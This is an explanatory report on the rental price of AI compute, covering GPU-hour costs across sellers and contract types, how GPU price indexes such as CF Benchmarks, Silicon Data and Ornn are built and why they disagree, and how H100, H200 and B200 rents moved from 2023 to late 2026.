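# Forecasting the Price of AI Compute: GPU Price Trackers, Prediction Markets and Futures

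## GPU-hours, contract types and why future prices matter

The price of AI compute is what companies and researchers pay to use the processors that train and run AI models. Those who do not own processors rent them, usually by the hour, and the hourly price has changed enough since 2023 to affect project costs. Several firms publish estimates of the current price. The future price is harder to know, and people estimate it from the cost of chips and data centres, from past prices, and from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Exchanges have also planned futures contracts, which fix a price today for a later date.

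### The GPU-hour

Most of the processors on the rental market are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images on screens, which takes a vast number of simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Running the model, called inference, means combining those parameters with a user's input. Nvidia is the dominant supplier. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI, which collects data on AI, puts Nvidia's share of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025 at over 66%.

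One GPU is rarely enough, partly because its memory is limited. Nvidia's H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a model with 400 billion parameters, at one byte each, fills five of them before it processes any text. A popular service needs many such groups to answer its users at once. Training on one GPU can also take too long. *SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An and colleagues, 2026) cites a commercial-grade video model that took 4,160 GPU-days to train on Nvidia's H200, at a cost of $200,000. That is more than eleven years on a single GPU, or a little over eight days on 500 GPUs if the work divided perfectly.

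The unit that makes these cases comparable is the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. The basic sum is

cost = number of GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour.

The video model took 4,160 GPU-days, or 99,840 GPU-hours, to train, so its $200,000 cost works out to almost exactly $2 per GPU-hour. At $3, the same training would have cost about $300,000. Large AI companies spend far more. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

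### Chip generations

Three Nvidia chips come up constantly in this market. The H100 dates from 2022. The H200 has essentially the same processor but more and faster memory, with 141 gigabytes compared to the H100's 80. Both belong to the generation Nvidia calls Hopper. The B200, released in 2024, belongs to the newer Blackwell generation.

A newer chip costs more per hour but also does more work, so it is the better buy only if the gain in speed exceeds the increase in price. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, allow a rough comparison. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026), a survey of list prices on 5 September by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, shows the cloud company Lambda charging $2.79 an hour for an A100 and $3.99 for an H100, or 43% more. In MLPerf, an industry speed test, Nvidia got up to 3.1 times as much training performance from an H100 as from an A100. At that ratio, an hour's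 worth of A100 work costs about $1.29 on an H100. But 3.1 is the best case, and a renter whose software runs only 1.4 times as fast on an H100 saves nothing by switching.

IntuitionLabs found that H200s, which have more memory than H100s but do arithmetic at much the same speed, rented for 25% to 30% more in 2026. The premium makes sense for large models, whose speed is often limited by memory rather than calculation. For newer chips, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for its successor, the B300, on 28 November. These prices are inferred rather than quoted, so they are not directly comparable with Lambda's price list.

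### Sellers and terms of rental

Renters choose among three kinds of seller. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the largest general cloud companies and rent out GPUs alongside storage, databases and other computing services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are smaller companies that specialise in GPUs. On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, independent owners list their machines and prices move with supply and demand.

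The same chip rents at very different rates across providers. The table gives on-demand list prices for one H100, as IntuitionLabs recorded them on 5 September 2026. On-demand means renting now without committing to a rental period. CoreWeave, Google and Microsoft quote prices for a machine with eight GPUs, so the table divides their prices by eight.

| Seller | Kind of seller | H100, per GPU-hour |
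|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Marketplace | $2.00 (median; lowest listing $1.33) |
| RunPod | Neocloud | $3.29 |
| Crusoe | Neocloud | $3.90 |
| Lambda | Neocloud | $3.99 |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | $6.16 |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | $6.88 |
| Google | Hyperscaler | $11.06 |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | $12.29 |

Some of the sixfold gap between the highest and lowest prices reflects differences in the product. Microsoft gives each H100 its own fast network link, which matters when hundreds of GPUs must work on one model, while the network on a marketplace machine depends on its owner. Differences in customers also explain some of the gap. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, says hyperscalers charge more because they mainly serve large enterprises, which rarely rent from the smaller neoclouds. The headline rate can also leave out other charges, such as data transfer fees.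 Amazon charges $0.09 for each gigabyte that leaves its cloud, so sending out 20 gigabytes an hour adds $1.80 an hour to the $6.88 rate. Crusoe charges nothing for the same traffic.

A list price also doesn't guarantee that a chip is available. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote on 23 September in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, that GPU supply "has gone to zero". That is an exaggeration, but a renter who finds nothing available at $3.29 may have to pay $6.88. Crusoe published no price for the B200 and asked customers to call.

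Rental terms affect the price about as much as the choice of seller does. On-demand rental is the most flexible option and usually the most expensive. Interruptible rental is cheaper because the cloud company may take the GPU back for another customer. Lai and colleagues report savings of 69% to 77% and a warning of 30 to 120 seconds before an interruption. (Cloud companies call this "spot" capacity, but in finance the "spot price" is the price of anything for use now.) Interruptions reduce the saving. CoreWeave's interruptible H100 cost $2.46 an hour in September, but if only 70% of a job's hours produce useful work, each useful hour costs $3.52.

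Under a fixed-term contract, the renter commits to paying for a set period, often one to three years, usually in return for a lower hourly rate. A three-year commitment cut the price of an H100 from $6.88 to $2.97 an hour at Amazon and from $11.06 to $4.86 at Google. But a fixed-term contract can also cost more than on-demand rental. Lambda charged $6.16 per GPU-hour for a dedicated 16-GPU cluster on terms of two weeks to a year, compared with $3.99 on demand, because the cluster comes with guaranteed fast links between machines.

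The last option is to own the chips. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, enough to rent one for roughly 11,400 hours at $2.97 an hour, or a little under 16 months of continuous use. Owners must also pay for the rest of the server, the building, the staff and the electricity, and they lose money if the chip sits idle or a better one makes it obsolete.

Customers who sign the three-year contract or buy the GPUs commit money today based on what they expect later prices to be. Amazon's contract costs about $78,000 per GPU over its term. The customer will have overpaid badly if comparable H100s rent for $1.50 an hour in the second and third years, but the contract will look like a bargain if they rent for $5.

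### Four costs that are easy to confuse

Reports that "AI is getting cheaper" and that "compute is getting more expensive" can both be true in the same month because they concern different quantities.

- The price per GPU-hour is the rent on the chip.
- The price per unit of computation is the rent divided by the number of arithmetic operations the chip completes in an hour. Engineers count these in FLOP, or floating-point operations.
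- The price per token is what a user pays for a model's output. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.
- The price per task at a fixed quality is what it costs to get a given job done to a given standard, with whichever model does it most cheaply.

They diverge because software improves while the chip stays the same. In an invented example, an H100 rents for $2 an hour and completes 1.5 billion billion useful operations in that time. It runs a model that produces 2 million tokens an hour and needs 10,000 tokens per task, so it finishes 200 tasks an hour. A year later, the rent has risen to $3 an hour. A new, smaller model does the task equally well, produces 13 million tokens an hour on the same chip and needs only a third as many tokens per task, so the chip finishes 3,900 tasks an hour.

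| Cost of | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU-hour | $2.00 | $3.00 | up 50% |
| A billion billion operations | $1.33 | $2.00 | up 50% |
| One million tokens | $1.00 | $0.23 | down 77% |
| One task | 1 cent | 0.077 cents | down 92% |

The 13-fold fall in the bottom row was chosen to match the best-known estimate of the real rate. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI on 28 September, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, required a model from OpenAI's o3 series and cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did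 as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The rate is an average over different cases. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics tests and 7- to 10-fold a year on the games. They fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score. Two years later, the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a lower rate, 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed it to competition between sellers, better hardware and better algorithms.

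Someone who keeps using the same model sees almost none of this decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared 21,024 posted prices and found that the price per token of a given model fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Adjusted for the rising quality of the models on sale, the price per token fell about 40% a year, still far less than the 13-fold estimate. Much of the difference is probably due to method, since Zhu averages across the market while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest adequate model. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but those data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and cannot test the 13-fold estimate. The 13-fold rate is best read as the decline available to a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever one appears, on work that resembles a benchmark.

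The 13-fold figure is a poor guide for forecasting rents because it describes tasks, while the prediction markets and planned futures concern GPU-hours. Cheaper tasks might even push rents up if users run so many more of them that total demand for chips grows.

### Measuring, forecasting and hedging

Measuring a price means establishing what a GPU-hour costs now. This is harder than pricing a share or a barrel of oil because there is no single place where everyone trades. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one attempt, an hourly dollar figure that combines prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. The result depends on the method used. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of neocloud transactions, at $2.74, with a median advertised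 rate of $3.53. A renter negotiating with a cloud company needs a measurement to judge the offer, and anyone who signs a contract whose payout depends on the price needs one too.

A laboratory needs a forecast of GPU-hour prices to decide whether to start a training run now or wait, and a neocloud needs one before it borrows money to buy chips that it must rent out for years. Mistakes are expensive for both. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recounts that before late 2025, most observers expected H100 and H200 rents to drop considerably as Blackwell chips arrived, and financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming that a GPU would remain worth running for six years. Demand then exceeded supply, and customers booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. A laboratory that had delayed renting because it expected prices to fall would have paid more.

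Hedging reduces the harm a price change can do, and it doesn't require a view on which way the price will go. A laboratory that will need 1,000 H100s for 90 days, starting in six months, will use 2.16 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.9 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour. If the rent rises to $3.50, the bill becomes $7.6 million, which a laboratory on a fixed grant may be unable to pay. It could sign a rental contract now at a fixed rate. Or it could make a financial agreement with someone who pays it the difference when a published index is above $2.74 and collects the difference when the index is below. At $3.50 the laboratory receives $1.6 million, and at $2.00 it pays $1.6 million, so its net cost stays at about $5.9 million either way.

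A neocloud with loans to repay worries instead that rents will fall, so it is a natural partner for the laboratory. The agreement protects the laboratory only to the extent that the index tracks the price the laboratory actually pays. If the index stays at $2.74 while the laboratory's supplier raises its price to $3.50, the laboratory receives nothing from the agreement and still owes the extra $1.6 million.

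## How price trackers are built and why they disagree

How a publisher builds its price index determines whether the index tracks the rent a laboratory pays. Several firms now publish an hourly or daily price for the H100. Their figures differ because they collect different prices, discard different ones as errors and average the rest by different rules.

### From raw quotes to one number

The publisher of a price tracker first has to decide exactly what it is pricing, because "one H100 for one hour" can describe several different products. The chip comes in a faster version (SXM) and a slower one (PCIe), and sellers rent it singly or in machines of eight, on demand or for years at a time. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026) introduced a daily series of indexes for the Chinese market, each named for the GPU model, memory, instance type, region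 and billing tier it covers.

The remaining steps are easiest to follow in the *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a rulebook from CF Benchmarks, a London firm that calculates reference prices. The rulebook is a draft dated 28 July that the firm's oversight body had not approved, so details may change.

CF Benchmarks tracks the on-demand rental price of a single H100 SXM. It automatically collects quotes from 15 sellers and excludes the hyperscalers. It gets quotes directly from RunPod and Vast.ai, and uses a rental platform called Shadeform to get them from 13 other clouds, including Lambda and Nebius. Each machine, region or configuration on offer counts as a separate quote, so one seller can supply many.

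Trackers then have to make the quotes comparable. Some of this is simple, such as dividing the price of an eight-GPU machine by eight or deleting duplicate listings. CF Benchmarks does little else, apart from excluding machines that the marketplace has not verified. It does not adjust for location or network speed.

A publisher can also estimate how much each feature adds to the price. Suppose that, across several hundred listings, machines with a fast network link rent for $0.60 an hour more than otherwise similar machines. The publisher can subtract $0.60 from every quote that includes the link and then treat all the quotes as prices for the same product. Statisticians call this hedonic adjustment. Silicon Data, a New York firm that publishes H100 and B200 indices, appears to do something similar. *Silicon Data's Carmen Li details practicalities of GPU futures market* (Bulusu, 2026) reports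 that the firm identifies the factors behind price differences and uses them to calculate a reference price. The firm has also built a performance test, SiliconMark, because clusters of identical chips can deliver different amounts of work depending on their networking and layout, as The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* explains.

But outsiders can't check such adjustments without the publisher's data, and the publisher may revise them. Silicon Data restated its historical values when it updated its method on 3 December 2025, according to the certification company AI CERTs. Anyone who had fitted a forecast to the old values would have had to refit it.

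To remove outliers, CF Benchmarks averages each seller's quotes and runs two checks on the result. It first drops any seller whose average has moved by more than 33% since the last accepted value. It then takes the median of the remaining sellers' averages (the middle value when they are in order) and drops any seller whose average is more than 60% away from it. If the median is $3.00, it keeps sellers whose averages are between $1.20 and $4.80. A seller that fails either check can return once its average is within 30% of the median.

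These rules exclude sellers more readily for sudden price changes than for lasting differences from the median. With the median at $3.00, a seller that has always charged $1.90 stays in the index. One that cuts its price from $4.50 to $1.90 in a single step drops out until it charges at least $2.10 or the median falls. This could matter because on-demand prices usually move in steps. SemiAnalysis describes sellers that hold a price for long periods and then change it all at once when their machines are full or idle.

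The surviving quotes get equal weight, except that CF Benchmarks limits any one seller to 25% of the total weight. Suppose a marketplace supplies 60 of 100 quotes, all at $2.00, and four clouds supply the other 40 at $3.50. A plain average gives $2.60. With the marketplace limited to 25%, the index is $3.13, about a fifth higher. CF Benchmarks redistributes the excess weight to the other sellers in proportion to the number of quotes each supplies. It does not check the limit again, so a cloud that supplied 20 of the 40 quotes would end up with 37.5% of the index.

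CF Benchmarks publishes the index every hour, without smoothing. If a seller's quote fails to arrive, the index uses that seller's last quote for up to 24 hours. If fewer than five sellers remain, CF Benchmarks republishes the previous figure and notifies its licensees. A single failure could cause this, because quotes for 13 of the 15 sellers come through Shadeform. If that feed failed for more than a day, only RunPod and Vast.ai would be left, and the index would stop changing even if market prices moved.

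### Six quotes, three averages

The choice of average can matter more than all the steps before it. The table lists six invented quotes for an H100, with the number of GPUs each seller offers.

| Seller | Price per GPU-hour | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace owner A | $1.60 | 40 |
| Marketplace owner B | $2.00 | 60 |
| Neocloud C | $2.60 | 300 |
| Neocloud D | $3.00 | 400 |
| Neocloud E | $3.80 | 200 |
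| Hyperscaler F | $7.00 | 1,000 |

- The mean is the sum of the prices divided by six: $20.00 ÷ 6 = $3.33.
- The median is halfway between the two middle prices, $2.60 and $3.00, or $2.80.
- The capacity-weighted mean multiplies each price by the seller's GPUs, adds up the results and divides by the total number of GPUs: $9,924 ÷ 2,000 = $4.96.

None of these figures is wrong. The median describes a typical seller, and the capacity-weighted mean describes a typical GPU. In this example, the hyperscaler owns about half the GPUs. Without it, the three figures are close, at $2.60, $2.60 and $2.92. So people who disagree about how to average prices may actually disagree about which sellers to include.

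Each average is also sensitive to different missing quotes. If marketplace owner A's quote goes missing, the median rises from $2.80 to $3.00 even though no seller has changed its price. The capacity-weighted mean rises only from $4.96 to $5.03, because A has little capacity. If the hyperscaler's quote goes missing, the capacity-weighted mean falls by 41%, while the median falls only from $2.80 to $2.60.

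### The main trackers

Two more publishers, Ornn and Compute Desk, build their indices from completed deals. Ornn says in *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* that it uses "real trades not scraped offers, not surveys, not estimates". *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) repeats the companies' claim that the Ornn Compute Price Index is the first to use only recorded transactions. Compute Desk uses verified private transactions, according to a press release from Nodal Exchange (2026), a US exchange for electricity futures.

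| Index | Prices that go in | How the publisher combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn Compute Price Index | Completed rentals | Launch material gives no formula |
| Silicon Data H100 and B200 | On-demand neocloud rents, with a separate hyperscaler tier for the H100 | Daily reference price from a model of price differences; launch material gives no weights |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and aggregators, plus contract surveys for the H100 | Hourly weighted mean, one price per provider, hyperscalers weighted more; exact weights undisclosed |
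| SemiAnalysis one-year contract | Monthly survey of over 100 buyers and sellers | Range from the 25th to the 75th percentile |
| CF Benchmarks H100 (draft) | On-demand quotes from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces | Hourly mean of quotes, with a 25% limit per seller |
| Compute Desk | Verified private deals | Daily "blended" price; launch material gives no weights |

Most of these publishers also do business in the market they measure. Ornn runs an exchange that matches buyers and sellers of compute, and it offers futures and other contracts whose payouts depend on its index. Its co-founder Wayne Nelms has also discussed the firm's market-making strategy with the technology broadcaster theCUBE. (A market maker stands ready to both buy and sell.) Galaxy, which invested in Ornn, praises the company in *Backing Ornn* for building the index, the contracts and the trading venue all at once. That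 combination is also a reason for caution about the index, because Ornn may gain or lose by the number it publishes. It would help to know how many of the recorded trades took place on Ornn's own exchange.

Silicon Data is in a similar position. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, also runs a GPU marketplace (theCUBE, *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*). According to The Next Web, its investors include the exchange CME Group and trading firms such as DRW, Jump and Wintermute. CME's planned futures settle on Silicon Data's indices, and the trading firms are likely to trade them. Bank of America and Citi have also invested, according to a notice on Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. Li told Bloomberg that she wants the firm to be "the independent referee". The Next Web points out that firms that need a commodity price often fund its publisher, so the arrangement is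 normal, but that doesn't make Silicon Data independent.

Compute Desk raised $45 million in November 2026. It sells indices built from individual invoices, a venue for buying capacity in advance and technology for settling deals in actual GPU time, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Compute Desk Wants to Give GPU Hours a Price Tape* (2026). Its backers include Anthropic, which spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute, and finance chiefs of hyperscalers, which rent compute out. Both have an interest in the price, though Anthropic would prefer it lower and the finance chiefs would prefer it higher.

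SemiAnalysis sells its detailed price data to institutions, helps AI laboratories find GPUs and has arranged some rentals. This work gives it first-hand knowledge of deals that never appear on a website, but also a financial interest in the market it covers. CF Benchmarks licenses its indices and hopes this one will support tradable products, such as perpetual contracts, which work like futures but never expire. CF Benchmarks doesn't mention a rental business of its own in its rulebook.

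Price indexes based on actual deals are more realistic than those based on advertised prices, but harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the same feeds could recompute the CF Benchmarks index from the draft rules, but those feeds contain only advertised prices. Ornn and Compute Desk start from what customers paid, and because the deals are private, outsiders have to trust the two providers. That trust matters more once contracts settle on an index, so regulators worry about manipulation.

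The different methods produce different price histories. The web guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, which favours Silicon Data, describes a "stark" gap between Silicon Data's H100 index and Ornn's on a chart from late May 2026. The guide also reports that Silicon Data's H100 price jumped 10% between December 2025 and January 2026. Over the same month, SemiAnalysis's composite rose from $2.81 to $2.82.

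Even SemiAnalysis's own H100 price series moved in opposite directions between October 2025 and March 2026. Its one-year contract price rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while its composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. By February, on-demand H100s had sold out. Sellers of on-demand capacity tend to keep their posted prices the same and let availability change, so a tracker of posted prices can show little change during a shortage. One-year contracts are negotiated individually, and their price reacted at once. The composite is supposed to include contract surveys as well, so either the surveys had little weight in those months or falls in other prices offset the increase.

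The one-year figure is less precise than it looks. It matches the midpoint of the surveyed range, which was $1.45 to $1.95 in October and $2.00 to $2.70 in March. The range is defined so that about half the surveyed prices fall outside it. The rates also assume that the customer pays 25% in advance, so a renter who pays monthly should expect a somewhat different price.

### Asking prices and transaction prices

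An asking price is what a seller advertises, and a transaction price is what a customer agrees to pay. In an October comparison by EconoTimes, the median asking price across 36 listings from 34 providers was $3.53, or 29% above the transaction index of $2.74. Some customers probably negotiated discounts of more than a fifth, but the gap could exist without any discounts.

Suppose three sellers advertise prices of $2.50, $3.50 and $4.50, and every customer pays the advertised price. The median advertised price is $3.50. If 80% of rentals go to the cheapest seller and 20% to the middle one, the average transaction price is $2.70. The two figures differ because a list of advertised prices counts each seller once, while a list of transactions counts a seller once for every rental.

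Transaction prices are usually a better guide for budgeting than advertised prices, provided the transactions resemble the planned purchase. SemiAnalysis says most GPU rental takes place under contracts of at least six months, at privately negotiated rates, and that public prices often change only after contract prices do. A laboratory negotiating a one-year contract for 500 GPUs therefore learns little from the advertised hourly price of one GPU.

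Transaction data can be out of date too. During the shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. An invoice from March 2026 may therefore show a price set in 2023, so a publisher working from invoices has to separate new deals from old ones. Transactions are also fewer than listings, so a change in the mix of large and small customers from one week to the next can move the average even when nobody's terms have changed.

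Shanghai Metals Market publishes one price series for China that combines actual transactions with representative public listings, and a separate series that covers listing prices.

### From $0.94 to $7.40

Published H100 prices in 2026 have included a $0.94 marketplace listing and a $7.40 hyperscaler benchmark, 7.9 times as much. The $2.00 median on Vast.ai in September and the $3.53 median advertised rate in October, both quoted earlier, divide this gap into three parts, but only roughly because the dates differ.

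| Step | From | To | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest listing to typical marketplace listing | $0.94 | $2.00 | 2.1 |
| Typical marketplace listing to typical advertised rate | $2.00 | $3.53 | 1.8 |
| Typical advertised rate to hyperscaler benchmark | $3.53 | $7.40 | 2.1 |

The cheapest of many listings is unusual. The machine may have a slow connection or an unproven owner, or be available only briefly. The $0.94 offer may have been genuine, and someone may have rented the machine, but it is a mistake to call that the price of an H100 and compare it with a benchmark that summarises a whole class of sellers.

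The other two steps mostly reflect differences in the product, such as the uneven networks on marketplace machines. Hyperscalers offer global infrastructure, service guarantees, compliance certifications, and built-in storage, networking and machine-learning services, according to *Pulse H100 SXM Hyperscaler OD*, the methodology of a small price tracker called Pulse Intelligence. A hospital that may process patient records only on certified systems can't use the $0.94 machine, but a student running an experiment overnight doesn't need certification.

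For this reason, Pulse Intelligence never mixes the tiers. Its hyperscaler index is the median price at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Silicon Data separates the tiers for the H100, and CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* specifies that the planned futures will follow the neocloud version. SemiAnalysis combines the tiers in its composite, which is a useful summary of the whole market but a price very few buyers pay.

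The $7.40 figure for hyperscalers is also rough, since their September prices for an H100 ranged from $2.97 an hour on a three-year contract with Amazon to $12.29 an hour on demand from Microsoft.

Trackers also contain outright errors, which publishers should remove. A publisher that forgets to divide the price of an eight-GPU machine by eight reports a per-GPU price eight times too high, an error about as large as the whole gap. It may also list an interruptible rental as on-demand, include a PCIe card in an SXM index or keep an expired listing. Automatic screens catch only some of these errors. Under the CF Benchmarks rules, a seller averaging $7.40 would fail the 60% check against a $3.00 median, but a single $0.94 quote from a verified machine would pass because the checks apply to each seller's average, not individual quotes.

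### When quotes go missing

Even a carefully defined index depends on receiving its price data. In *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (November 2026), Wong tested the effect of missing data by deleting parts of a record of real prices and comparing the resulting index with the original.

The record consists of daily asking prices on Vast.ai for five GPU models: the H100, the A100 and three gaming cards, the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090. Wong divided the offers for each model into up to six groups, by whether the machine was in a data centre and how many GPUs it had. Each day's index is the median of the groups' prices. Wong used earlier data to set the rules, then tested them on 190 days ending on 9 March 2026, with 5,800 simulations in 27 scenarios.

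The study measures errors in log points, defined as

error = 100 × |ln(damaged index ÷ original index)|,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small errors, a log point is close to 1%. An error of 7.74 log points means the damaged index is 8.0% too high or 7.4% too low. The advantage over percentages is symmetry. A price that doubles from $2 to $4 and then halves again has risen by 100% and fallen by 50%, but in log points both moves are 69.3. In the six-quote example, the loss of owner A's quote moved the median from $2.80 to $3.00, an error of 6.9 log points.

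In the basic version of the test, the index appears only on days when at least three groups are visible and the number of GPUs on offer is at least 60% of its recent level. "Coverage" is the share of days that meet both conditions. Wong also tried rebuilding the index by using each missing group's last known price for up to seven days and recalculating the median.

| What went missing | Coverage | Error on published days (log points) | Error after rebuilding the groups |
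|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of quotes | 0.78 | 4.99 | 1.04 |
| The whole source, a week at a time | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Half the groups, a week at a time | 0.72 | 2.14 | not tested |
| Mainly the low-price groups | 0.86 | 7.74 | 0.86 |
| Mainly the high-price groups | 0.82 | 5.53 | 1.09 |
| Mainly machines with eight or more GPUs | 0.77 | 5.12 | 1.30 |

When the whole source goes down, the index is missing on about 44 of the 190 days. Wong notes that its error on the other days is necessarily zero, because whenever any data arrive, all of them do. The missing days are inconvenient, but everyone can see them.

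Losing the low-price groups is worse because it is easy to miss. The index still appears on 86% of days and looks normal, but it is off by about 8%, or 22 cents at a price of $2.74 an hour. For the laboratory in the earlier example, which needs 2.16 million GPU-hours, that comes to about $480,000.

Rebuilding the groups cut this kind of error to about 1 log point. Repeating the last published index for up to seven days hardly helped. When the low-price groups were missing, it left an error of 7.56 log points, compared with 0.86 after rebuilding. The comparison isn't quite fair, because rebuilding uses each group's price history and the simpler method uses only the final index, but it still gives publishers a good reason to keep that history. When the whole source was down, rebuilding had no advantage. Both methods then repeated the last published value, which let them publish on 99% of days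 with an error of 0.94.

Another remedy, replacing each day's figure with the median of the past seven published values, did less well. It slightly reduced the average error from random losses, from 4.99 to 4.66 log points. But the smoothed index got the direction of price changes wrong 60% of the time, compared with 35% for the unsmoothed one, which makes it a poor basis for judging whether rents are rising.

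The other remedy was to withhold the figure on days when the data looked unreliable. This reduced the error in all ten cases tested, by an average of 0.25 log points, but lowered coverage by another 10 percentage points. Wong's main scoring rule added a penalty of 0.05 log points for each percentage point of lost coverage, so the average penalty was 0.5 log points, twice the reduction in error, and withholding improved the score in none of the ten cases. With a penalty one-fifth as large, it improved the score in eight. Whether to withhold the figure depends on how much a missing day matters to the user, and Wong had no data on that.

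When an input is missing, CF Benchmarks and SemiAnalysis already reuse that input's last value, much as Wong's rebuilding method does. But CF Benchmarks stops after 24 hours, so it would be exposed to longer gaps that Wong's seven-day version could fill.

The exact error sizes may not apply to other indices. They come from asking prices on a single marketplace, over one test period, with at most six groups per GPU. Three of the five GPU models are gaming cards that large AI laboratories rarely rent. Wong chose which data to delete, so the study can't measure how often real feeds fail in each way. The error also depends on the type of average. In one comparison, weighting the groups by the number of GPUs on offer, instead of taking the median, cut the error from 5.31 to 2.13 log points.

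Deciding what counts as an error is also difficult. On a real marketplace, a cheap listing may vanish because the feed failed or because someone rented the machine, and the listing record alone doesn't show which. Wong treats every deleted quote as a fault in the data. But if the machine was rented, the next customer faces a higher price, and an index that keeps the old quote for a week will hide the start of a shortage.

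## What GPU rental prices have done since 2023 and why

GPU rental prices fell for roughly two years after the 2023 shortage, reached a low in October 2025 and then rose steeply, with the largest increases for newer chips. These prices come from several indexes, so two figures are comparable only if they use the same index and contract type.

### The 2023 shortage and the long fall

Demand for H100s jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia and its suppliers could not keep up. During the resulting shortage, which SemiAnalysis dates to 2023 and 2024, server makers raised their profit margins so much that server prices spiked.

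Then the GPUs arrived, and until late 2025 cloud companies had far more of them idle than they do now. Several neoclouds would compete for the same customer. They accepted low rents rather than leave GPUs idle, partly because they expected the next generation of chips to undercut them. SemiAnalysis has tracked contract prices since 2023 but keeps most of the data for subscribers, so public data show the direction of prices in these years more clearly than their levels.

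The low point in rental prices is better documented. In October 2025, an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in SemiAnalysis's survey. At that rate, an owner would have to rent out the chip continuously for 2.3 years to earn back its $34,000 purchase price.

### The climb since October 2025

The one-year H100 rental price passed $2 in late January 2026 and reached $2.35 in March. SemiAnalysis also reported that the price rose 15% to 20% in February and expected a similar increase by the end of March. Two such increases would take the price from $2 to at least $2.65, so the $2.35 figure was probably recorded before the increases were complete.

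Short-term prices for newer chips rose even faster. The venture investor Tunguz reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April on Ornn's index of completed rentals. Its premium over the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80, so the H200 rose from $2.03 to $3.15. The B200's starting price looks low, since the older H100 cost more than that on a one-year contract in March. Part of the jump may be due to the index lagging a shortage that had already begun.

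The B200's rental price kept rising until July. In *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, an analysis for the data company Dune, Armani (2026) put it at $6.17 on Ornn's index on 17 August, 13% below its level on 20 July, which implies a July price of about $7.09. The H200 was at $4.99, the same as four weeks earlier.

Reports of the H100's price in July and August conflict, with one giving about $1.70 and another about $2.75. In Armani's data, the H100 price implied by trading on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, was about $1.70 in March and about $2.75 in August, so the lower figure may date from March. Other evidence also favours the higher figure. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*, a weak source, reports that an Ornn contract tied to H100 rents peaked at $2.94 on 25 May and then lost 3% to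 9%. An index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October. The $2.75 figure is therefore likelier, but none of this evidence comes from Ornn's own H100 index for July and August, so the conflict remains unresolved.

Prices for the newer chips rose again in the autumn. According to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report of 4 December, the B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months on Ornn's index, while SemiAnalysis recorded only a modest increase. EconoTimes, which did not name the index it used, gave implied prices for 28 November of $9.52 for the B200, up 4.7% in a week, and $6.88 for the H200, up 14.7%.

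| Date in 2026 | Measure | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Ornn index, completed rentals | – | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| March | SemiAnalysis, one-year contract | $2.35 | – | – |
| March | Implied by Kalshi trading | about $1.70 | – | – |
| Late April | Ornn index | – | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| 20 July | Ornn index | – | about $4.99 | about $7.09 |
| 17 August | Ornn index | – | $4.99 | $6.17 |
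| August | Implied by Kalshi trading | about $2.75 | – | – |
| Early September | Ornn index | – | – | $6.38 |
| Mid-October | Neocloud transaction index | $2.74 | – | – |
| 28 November | Implied price, index unnamed | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 |
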